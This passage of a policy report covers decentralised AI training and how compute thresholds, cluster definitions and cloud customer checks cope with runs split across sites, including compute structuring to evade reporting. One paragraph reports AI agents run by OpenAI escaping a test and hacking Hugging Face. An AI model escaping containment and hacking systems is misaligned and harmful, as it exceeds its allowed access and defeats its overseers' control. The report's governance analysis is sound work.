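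The resulting model was respectable but well behind the frontier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on almost twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on several other tests. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 FLOP per weight per token. Applied to the main internet-based runs, with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 as a comparison, it gives:

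| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Compute | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | About 8,000 |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | About 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | About 1,000 |

Grok 4 dates from 2025, so the gap to the largest runs of late 2026 is probably wider.

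In November 2026, Core Automation trained a model of roughly 32 billion weights on clusters about 9,000 miles apart, connected by a link of 25 gigabits per second. Sending one full 16-bit gradient over that link takes about 20 seconds. Exchanging full gradients after every batch would be impractical, because each batch would need nearly seven minutes of calculation to keep the sending time below 5% of calculation time. The distance itself adds a delay of only about 70 milliseconds each way. The run is notable more for its distance than its size, because a model with 32 billion weights would need more than 2,500 trillion training tokens to match Grok 4's compute.

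All the methods based on DiLoCo require each site to hold a complete copy of the model, so the smallest useful site grows with the model. This requirement is why Covenant-72B excluded home computers. Pluralis Research, a company working on decentralised training, avoids it by giving each participant only some of the model's layers. Participants must then pass intermediate results to one another throughout every step. Pluralis compresses those results by up to 100 times. Larger models also need less communication relative to calculation, because calculation grows with the square of a layer's width while the data passed between layers grows only in proportion to it. Pluralis has used this approach to train a model of 7.5 billion weights with volunteers. If the approach scales, the size of individual machines will no longer limit who can take part.

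### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

The runs above were pre-training runs, in which every site must help update the weights. Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites. For reasoning models, the current model usually makes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

Chips that only generate attempts don't need to exchange gradients. They receive a copy of the weights and send back text. A 10,000-token attempt is a few tens of kilobytes, whereas a 16-bit gradient for a model with 32 billion weights is 64 gigabytes. Sending out new weights is still a large transfer, but it goes in one direction and doesn't have to interrupt the work. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, chips keep generating attempts with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind,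 while the new weights are being sent.

Generation also takes more chip-hours than calculating the updates, because the chips generating attempts spend much of their time reading weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts and then train an existing model with 32 billion weights. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. Discarding groups of attempts that taught the model nothing, because they were all equally good or bad, raised generation's share of the compute further.

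At that ratio, four-fifths of the compute could be almost anywhere, and only the remaining fifth needs fast connections. If developers spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning, a larger share can run on scattered chips without the losses measured for DiLoCo. Prime Intellect nevertheless ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at a single location, so scattered sites aren't necessarily the better choice when a good cluster is available, even for work that is easy to spread out.

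### Will internet-based training reach the frontier?

Epoch AI forecast in December 2025 that internet-based training would keep growing quickly but would not catch up with the frontier this decade. The largest such runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would match frontier runs around mid-2031.

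More recent evidence suggests that the gap may not be closing that fast. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and their technical reports appeared about 15 months apart. That is growth of about fivefold a year, the same as at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in the table above suggests 20-fold growth.

Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to be the obstacle. It estimates that stronger compression could have allowed INTELLECT-1's network to train a model eight times as large, with 64 times the compute, and that overlapping communication with calculation could have quadrupled the compute again. Together, these would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without faster connections. That is far more compute than the projects have used so far, and roughly a thirtieth of Grok 4's. Developers have not tested the combination at that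 scale, and each technique somewhat reduces the model's quality.

Obtaining the chips is harder. Epoch AI estimated the effective speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than that of a frontier data centre such as Microsoft's in Atlanta. The details that Lidin and colleagues published imply that twenty participants, each processing about 12 million tokens per round, would have reached only around 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, nearly 4,000 times less than the data centre.

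To judge how large such networks could become, Epoch AI looked at two existing ones:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computer time to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Over 100 days, that would supply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4.
- The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could perform a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

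The Bitcoin figure is several times Grok 4's compute, but people buy Bitcoin equipment because the network pays them. Covenant-72B also rewarded its participants, but the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule because fewer joined than planned. A training network would have to pay much more to attract tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and it would compete for them with AI companies that can use them more efficiently in one place.

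Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that internet-based runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current pace could last three to six years. That duration looks too long. At 20-fold a year, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years. The frontier would have grown about 100-fold in that time at its own pace. The largest internet-based run would then still be less than a tenth the size of the largest frontier run, even before counting any loss of quality from using many replicas. This strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion, provided that its comparisons are a fair guide to how many chips people would contribute.

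The shortage of chips doesn't apply to a company like Google, which already owns large campuses and develops these methods itself. Low-communication training removes its need for a special network, but its campuses remain as easy to find as before. The smaller runs that groups can manage over the internet still matter for regulation. Epoch AI points out that if enforcement depends on finding large data centres, rules can reach only models too large to train this way. This lower limit rises each time scattered groups complete a larger run, and a network the size of Folding@home would raise it to about the level of GPT-4.

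## Reporting rules based on training compute and cluster size

Rules that make AI developers report to a government use two kinds of compute threshold. A model threshold applies to the total operations used to train one model, measured in FLOP. A cluster threshold applies to the number of operations per second a set of chips could perform, whether or not anyone has trained a model on them. Splitting a training run across several campuses doesn't reduce the model's total, which includes the operations at every campus, but it can bring a cluster below its threshold, depending on how the rule defines a cluster.

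### Thresholds on a model's total compute

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, so a company planning a large run may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The provider can argue that the model is less risky than its compute suggests, but it still has to notify the Commission. It must also test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

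California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer, and must publish a transparency report when releasing the model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of the model.

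Developers do not have to state in any of these documents how much compute they used. The transparency report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not the chips or sites used to train it. SB 53 therefore uses compute to decide who must report, but does not create a record of training runs. The EU comes closer to creating one, because providers must keep technical documentation that includes training compute and training time, and the Commission can ask for it. That documentation does not have to include where the training took place.

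New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 and closely resemble California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft with the three state laws and finds that its definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" largely match theirs. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, but a company that wrongly considers itself below the threshold would not hire an auditor.

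The table compares these laws with two American measures that also had cluster thresholds:

| Rule | What triggers it | Who receives the report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | At release; within 15 days of discovering an incident |
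| New York RAISE Act | As in California | The public and a state office | Within 72 hours for incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | The public and the state | From 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP, or cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second | US Commerce Department | On a continuing basis |
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 (never adopted) | Training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | US Commerce Department | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |

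### Who calculates the total

Under all these rules, the developer calculates its own total. The Commission's guidelines accept any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, and describe two. The first uses the chips' speed and the training time, so a developer with several campuses would calculate a figure for each site and add them up. The second is the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active weight per token, which requires no information about sites.

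For Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW cluster, the hardware method gives about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The second method, with 4 trillion active weights and 2,000 trillion training tokens, gives 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An official could compare the two figures, and a developer that had left out a few campuses would have trouble making them agree. The check is limited because the developer also supplies the number of tokens.

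The definition of training compute matters more when developers split training across sites. The Commission's guidelines include compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, such as that used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. If a developer doing reinforcement learning used four times as much compute to generate attempts as to update weights, as INTELLECT-2 did, and counted only the updates, it would report a fifth of the real figure. A total of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be reported as 4 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold. SB 53's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes the attempts, wherever they are generated.

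### Several jurisdictions and several owners

None of the model thresholds depends on where the chips are. The AI Act applies to providers that put a model on the EU market, even if they trained it elsewhere. The definitions in California's SB 53 don't mention location. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, covered models that a company developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state. A company that trained a model in Wisconsin and Georgia could therefore have to report to authorities in the EU, California, New York and Illinois without having a training site in any of them. Enforcement is harder because none of these authorities could simply enter a data centre in Wisconsin to check the figures.

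Ownership is less straightforward. A company that rents chips from four others has used all the compute itself and must count all of it. But if five unrelated firms jointly train a model, each contributing 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 4 × 10²⁶, which makes it a frontier model under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Each firm could argue that it used only its own share. If that argument succeeded, the model would have no frontier developer. A court might well reject it, especially if one of the firms had started the project. SB 53 combines affiliates only when measuring revenue, not compute.

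The Commission's guidelines address joint projects more directly. If a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but sometimes the consortium itself. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

The possible gap in SB 53 matters little so far for groups that train over the internet. Covenant-72B's training compute was a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. If the compute used in such runs grows fivefold a year, the largest will pass the EU threshold about two years after Covenant-72B and California's more than a year after that.

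### When linked campuses count as one cluster

Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order set temporary technical thresholds and directed the Commerce Department to write permanent ones. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains the appeal of a similar arrangement, in which Congress sets a basic definition and an agency updates the technical details.

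The order temporarily defined a cluster as a set of machines that were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that indirect connections count, so if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same set. But machines in separate data centres could not form one cluster, however fast the link between them, because the definition required a single site.

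The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule of September 2024 dropped the wording on co-location but kept "transitively connected", and raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It kept the capacity threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, but measured capacity without sparsity, a chip feature that can double the advertised speed by skipping some of the arithmetic. The proposal applied to foreign branches of American companies, so a campus abroad could have counted. The department never adopted the rule.

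Whether two campuses counted as one cluster would then have depended on how officials measured the speed of the link between them. If they counted the link's total capacity, almost any dedicated fibre connection would have passed, since one port on Meta's long-distance switches carries 800 gigabits per second. If they divided that capacity among the machines at a campus, only some links would have passed. A campus with 80,000 chips has about 10,000 machines of eight chips each. A 6-petabit link, as in Epoch AI's example, would give each machine 600 gigabits per second, twice the minimum. A link with the capacity of WhiteFibre's 12 strands, about 0.3 petabits per second, would give each machine 30 gigabits per second, a tenth of the minimum.

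Low-communication training causes a bigger problem for this definition. Charles and colleagues estimated that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need links of 324 gigabits per second with ordinary training, but only 4.3 with DiLoCo. Only ordinary training would exceed the 300-gigabit threshold, although the model and the chips are the same. The threshold made sense when separate machines needed a fast network to train a model together, but it is now a poor guide to which sites work together.

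A rule could instead count all the AI chips that one company owns or rents, regardless of how they are connected. The total would include chips that serve users, so it would overstate how many the company could use in a single training run. But a company could not avoid reporting by changing how it connects its chips, and the total would still give an upper limit on the size of run it could attempt.

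### Five campuses with 80,000 H100s each

Suppose that one company has five linked campuses, each with 80,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the traditional format for AI training. Each campus therefore has a peak capacity of

80,000 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

and the five together have 4 × 10²⁰. The cluster threshold of 10²⁰ corresponds to 100,000 H100s.

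| How officials count | Peak operations per second | At or above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each campus separately, as under the 2023 order | 8 × 10¹⁹ | No, 20% below |
| All five as one system, as possible under the 2024 proposal | 4 × 10²⁰ | Yes, four times the threshold |
| Each campus separately, using the chips' 8-bit speed | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | Yes |

Under the 2023 order, the company would have had no cluster to report, despite owning four times the threshold capacity. However, the order did not specify a number format, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for much of their training. If capacity is measured in that format, as in the last row, the company would have had to report all five campuses despite splitting its capacity among them.

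Under a co-location rule, the company could avoid a reporting duty, but it could not hide the campuses, because the chips at each would draw more than 100 MW.

For the model threshold, suppose the company trains one model on all the chips and they achieve 30% of their peak speed. The campuses together perform

0.3 × 4 × 10²⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

or about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. The run reaches the EU threshold after roughly one day and the Californian one after less than ten. If it lasts 40 days, each campus contributes about 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below 10²⁶, but the model's total is 4.1 × 10²⁶. Only the total counts for SB 53, and the order's separate model threshold would have covered the run as well.

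Under the order's cluster rule, officials could still have learned where computing capacity was before anyone used it, because the rule applied to equipment that a company merely possessed. A model threshold gives them less warning unless, like the EU's, it requires notice as soon as a company knows that it will exceed the limit.

### Does splitting a run defeat thresholds?

Soon after the veto of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that developers could spread out their training to hide its full scale from the government. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he wrote that there are perhaps quite a few ways to divide 10²⁶ operations. Ball did not expect OpenAI or other leading companies to do this and was more concerned about some other actor. His main example is a rule that makes data centres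 identify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute. A developer could avoid being identified by using several facilities and staying below the limit at each.

Ball added that this might never become practical. He wrote that nobody knew whether a training run could span data centres owned by different companies, how far apart the data centres could be, or whether a run could mix different kinds of chips. The internet-based runs and Google's tests with mixed chips have since shown that training can work across different owners, long distances and mixed chips, though only far below frontier scale.

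Ball's example shows that a limit for each facility is easy to avoid, and the five campuses show the same weakness in the 2023 order's cluster rule. But his argument shifts from 10²⁶ operations for a model to a limit on what a customer uses in one place. A developer who splits up a model's 10²⁶ operations still has to report them, because the model's total includes every part. Unlike the developer, who knows the whole run, cloud providers see only their own customers' jobs.

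Splitting a training run across sites can push a model over SB 53's compute threshold. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but doesn't reduce how much they need. Epoch AI's estimate of the quality penalty suggests that five sites using DiLoCo would need about 1.4 times as much compute as one site to train an equally good model. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on one campus would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ on five, which would make it a frontier model under SB 53.

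Ball's more lasting point is that split runs are harder for governments to detect. Splitting a run doesn't remove the legal duty to report it, but a developer willing to break the law could report a false total, or none. To check the total against a count of chips, officials would need to know which campuses took part in the run, and the reporting rules don't require anyone to tell them.

### Weaknesses that location doesn't explain

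Thresholds have other problems that would remain even if every developer trained in a single building. The main one is that developers keep learning to do more with less compute. Ball points out that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion weights matched it on important benchmarks. Lawmakers who raise a threshold to spare smaller companies may therefore exempt models that were recently at the frontier. Reasoning models added another problem because they perform better when they use more compute to answer a question, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count that compute.

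Anthropic gave the clearest evidence of this problem so far on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish posted on X that "most of the Claude models we released this year" took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the posts, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, so it is comparable with SB 53's total. A reply there notes that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because McCandlish said only "most".

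Anthropic had previously made a similar statement about a single model. In a note that Willison (2025) published, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. McCandlish's statement suggests that many of them didn't need to be much bigger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned that efficiency gains could let developers train risky models below SB 53's threshold, and cited DeepSeek's latest models as examples already below it.

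SB 53's $500 million revenue test doesn't solve this problem, because it determines which frontier developers have extra duties but doesn't bring models below 10²⁶ FLOP into the law. A company with billions in revenue doesn't have to publish a transparency report for such a model. If the model causes a critical safety incident, the law encourages the company to report it but doesn't require it to.

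McCandlish also blamed reliance on the compute threshold for the rules not covering a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack was carried out by agents run by OpenAI that had escaped from a test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Compute may not be the whole explanation, because most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the remaining one requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A hack that caused limited damage could fall outside all of them even if the model had been trained with far more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

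Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that such a low threshold would burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. McCandlish's statement, four days after Sacks spoke, suggests many important models are much closer to the threshold. Sacks's concern about small companies is easier to address, because a law can combine a lower compute threshold with a revenue test.

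According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a model or developer is covered. Revenue is relatively easy to verify because large companies usually have audited accounts, but training compute is hard to verify, especially if the developer has used several sites. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies, which would make the threshold less important.

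In comments on an earlier California policy report, LawAI called compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and recommended combining them with capability tests, exemptions and tiered duties. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can't test a model's capabilities until it exists. Anthropic's announcement doesn't remove that advantage, although a filter at 10²⁶ FLOP now lets a lot through.

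Another possible measure is a model's loss at the end of pre-training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and discussed the measure's advantages and drawbacks. Loss is measured on the model itself, so the number of campuses doesn't affect the method. But pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which accounts for many of a model's practical skills and is the easiest stage to spread across sites.

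### Company tests and the bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, combines a model threshold with tests of a company's size. The July 2026 text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same 10²⁶ total as California and also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its definitions refer to neither sites nor clusters. Above the basic tier of frontier developers are two larger ones, which measure each company together with its affiliates over the previous three years:

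| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, used revenue alone to determine which developers it covered. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a laboratory with plenty of investment but no sales could have trained frontier models without any obligations under that draft. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap in its basic tier, where transparency and incident reporting rules apply to any developer above the compute threshold. A laboratory with no sales would still escape the stricter tiers, however much it spent, because those require both revenue and spending.

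The spending test works well for split training. A company that trains on five campuses, or rents chips from five providers, pays for all of them, and the bill counts that spending however the company records it in its accounts. The test is less useful for a community project whose volunteers each pay for their own machines, because the volunteers may not be affiliates and the project may have no revenue.

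The July text would let the regulator raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, as *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, confirms. It gives the regulator no power to lower them, which is surprising given McCandlish's statement. The regulator would have to take efficiency gains into account, but if those gains made a lower compute threshold necessary, Congress would have to pass another law.

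Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revision as adding a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. By early December the bill had two serious rivals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to developing frontier models.

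Compute is one of those inputs, and a limit on it would require a company-wide total that includes every campus and every rented chip. Evaluators working inside the company could check that total better than officials who receive only a report, if the evaluators could see training records as well as test finished models.

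## Cloud customer checks when a job uses several providers

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider also has a record of the training run. The provider counts chips and hours for billing, so its figure doesn't depend on what the developer tells regulators. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would use that record by requiring providers to identify their largest customers and, in some proposals, to report large training runs. But each provider can count only the computing it sold, so no single provider can measure the whole job when a developer splits it among several.

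### How a customer check works

Banks have long had to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted this duty to companies that rent out AI chips. Under their proposal, a provider would take four steps:

1. It converts each customer's chip-hours into FLOP and sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold.
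2. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it). It checks these details against government registries and asks what the computing is for and whether the customer will rent any of it to others.
3. It cuts off any customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks.
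4. It keeps records of the customers it accepted and refused, watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, and reports customers that match a government list of warning signs. These might include ties to a sanctioned company, unexplained funding, or a request for far more compute than leading models need.

The provider can calculate a customer's total compute from chip-hours, without seeing the customer's code or data. But this total is only a rough guide to the compute used to train any one model. Egan and Heim note that developers may use two to four times as much compute as the final training run needs, because they refine a model over several attempts. A customer that has rented 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with as little as 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

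Egan and Heim suggested a threshold near the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute or far more. They also expected providers to know about large orders in advance, because customers have to negotiate with sales staff to get thousands of scarce chips. Splitting a run across providers would weaken both expectations, because it would replace one very large order with several medium-sized ones.

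In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for providers, as record keepers, verifiers and sometimes enforcers of AI rules.

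The identity checks come from an order that President Trump signed in 2021, and the reporting duty comes from Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Until the department set its own test, the 2023 order counted a model as large enough to report if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster in a single data centre. A foreign customer's run across two campuses might therefore have been exempt, even if one provider owned both. President Trump revoked the 2023 order before the department had adopted a final rule. A proposed rule is little evidence of how well identity checks would work in practice, though Ansari treats them as a working precedent.

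### Who can see a run on five campuses

The effect of splitting a run depends on who owns the campuses. In the earlier example, a 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP run is split across five campuses with 80,000 H100s each. Suppose providers must check any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Who owns the campuses | What the providers' records show | Does a provider have to check the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud provider | 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one customer | Yes |
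| Five cloud providers | 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one customer, in five separate sets of records | No |
| The developer | Nothing, because there is no customer | No |

A single provider can see the whole run however far apart its campuses are, because it assigns the chips and bills the customer. In the two-site cluster that Lagonsin describes, WhiteFibre sells the computing, so it knows what each customer uses at both sites. QTS, the landlord, may not know who the customers are. A KYC duty therefore works best if it falls on the company that sells the computing rather than the building's owner.

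When a training run is split across five providers, each provider's records are accurate but don't show the size of the whole run. Large AI developers often rent from several providers for ordinary reasons, such as no single provider having enough chips, so having several contracts isn't a sign of evasion.

How providers convert chip-hours to FLOP also matters. The table assumes they know that the chips achieve 30% of their peak speed. If providers counted at peak speed instead, each would record 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its campus, and all five would have to check the customer. However, many customers would then reach the threshold after using less than a third of the compute it specifies.

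Customer checks don't apply to a developer that owns its campuses, however many it has. Such developers include Google and Meta, so a KYC rule would miss some of the largest training runs. Egan and Heim suggest that the term "compute provider" could cover companies that use their own chips, but they think the Commerce Department would probably need extra legal authority for that. These companies would also be keeping records on themselves, so officials would lose the independent count that makes cloud records useful. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers the possibility that developers will arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring.

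### Remote access to American chips

In 2026, American lawmakers and officials focused on Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips through the cloud, a narrower problem than general customer checks. US export controls restrict sales of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them from cloud providers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

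The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The controls would require a finding that use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The think tank IAPS supports the legislation but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the legislation was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

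BIS then issued an interim rule without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS (2026) described it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule controls the chips, not the rental service. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The restriction also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

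"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 30% of their peak speed, that many chips would take about 500 days to reach even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than those Egan and Heim had in mind.

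The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This clearly improves on the 2023 order because a provider with several connected campuses has to add them together. The limit may not cover a customer who rents from unrelated providers in the same way. The definition seems to describe a network run by one operator, so two companies' data centres might not count as linked just because a customer's software sends data between them. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for industry to comment on, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

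In practice, the rule requires data-centre operators to check where their customers' ultimate parents are based. Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule doesn't affect American or European developers, however many providers they use or however large their models are.

The same rule formally removed most of an earlier attempt to involve cloud providers. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, treated it as a warning sign if a provider would "assist in training" certain powerful models for companies based outside approved countries. That wording could have covered a provider that supplied only part of a training run, if it knew what the run was for. BIS had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

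### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means dividing a training job among providers or accounts so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The name comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers split large sums into smaller deposits to avoid the reports. This is now a crime under US law, even if the money is legitimate.

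Egan and Heim also draw a lesson from banking, where regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985 and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers. A KYC rule for computing might likewise lead to little structuring until regulators enforced it seriously.

The comparison is imperfect because, unlike cash deposits, parts of a training job that run at the same time need to communicate with one another. Until recently, this required links that few customers of separate providers could arrange. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training removes much of this obstacle and makes structuring "significantly more feasible than before", but they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

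A developer can also split a job over time, by stopping training at one provider and resuming from the partly trained model at another. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider this the most straightforward way to split a job, because the training hardly changes. It doesn't require DiLoCo or similar methods. Thresholds that apply to each provider separately would therefore be weak even if training at several sites at once still required petabit fibre between them.

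Structuring seems unattractive for a well-known developer. The developer would risk its reputation to avoid a customer check it could easily pass, and training on five sites with DiLoCo might take about 1.4 times as much compute. A company that export controls bar from renting the chips at all has much more to gain. If structuring becomes common, rules like the one BIS issued in November are a more likely cause than reporting duties.

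### Adding the parts together

Detecting structuring requires combining records from different providers. Seferis and Fist conclude that this is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each knows its customers, and that all of them report large jobs to one another or to a central body.

Their method examines one customer at a time. For jobs that follow one another, it adds up the compute C₁ to Cₖ and divides the total by the time t that they took together. The customer comes up for inspection if

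C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ ≥ C or (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ) ÷ t ≥ R

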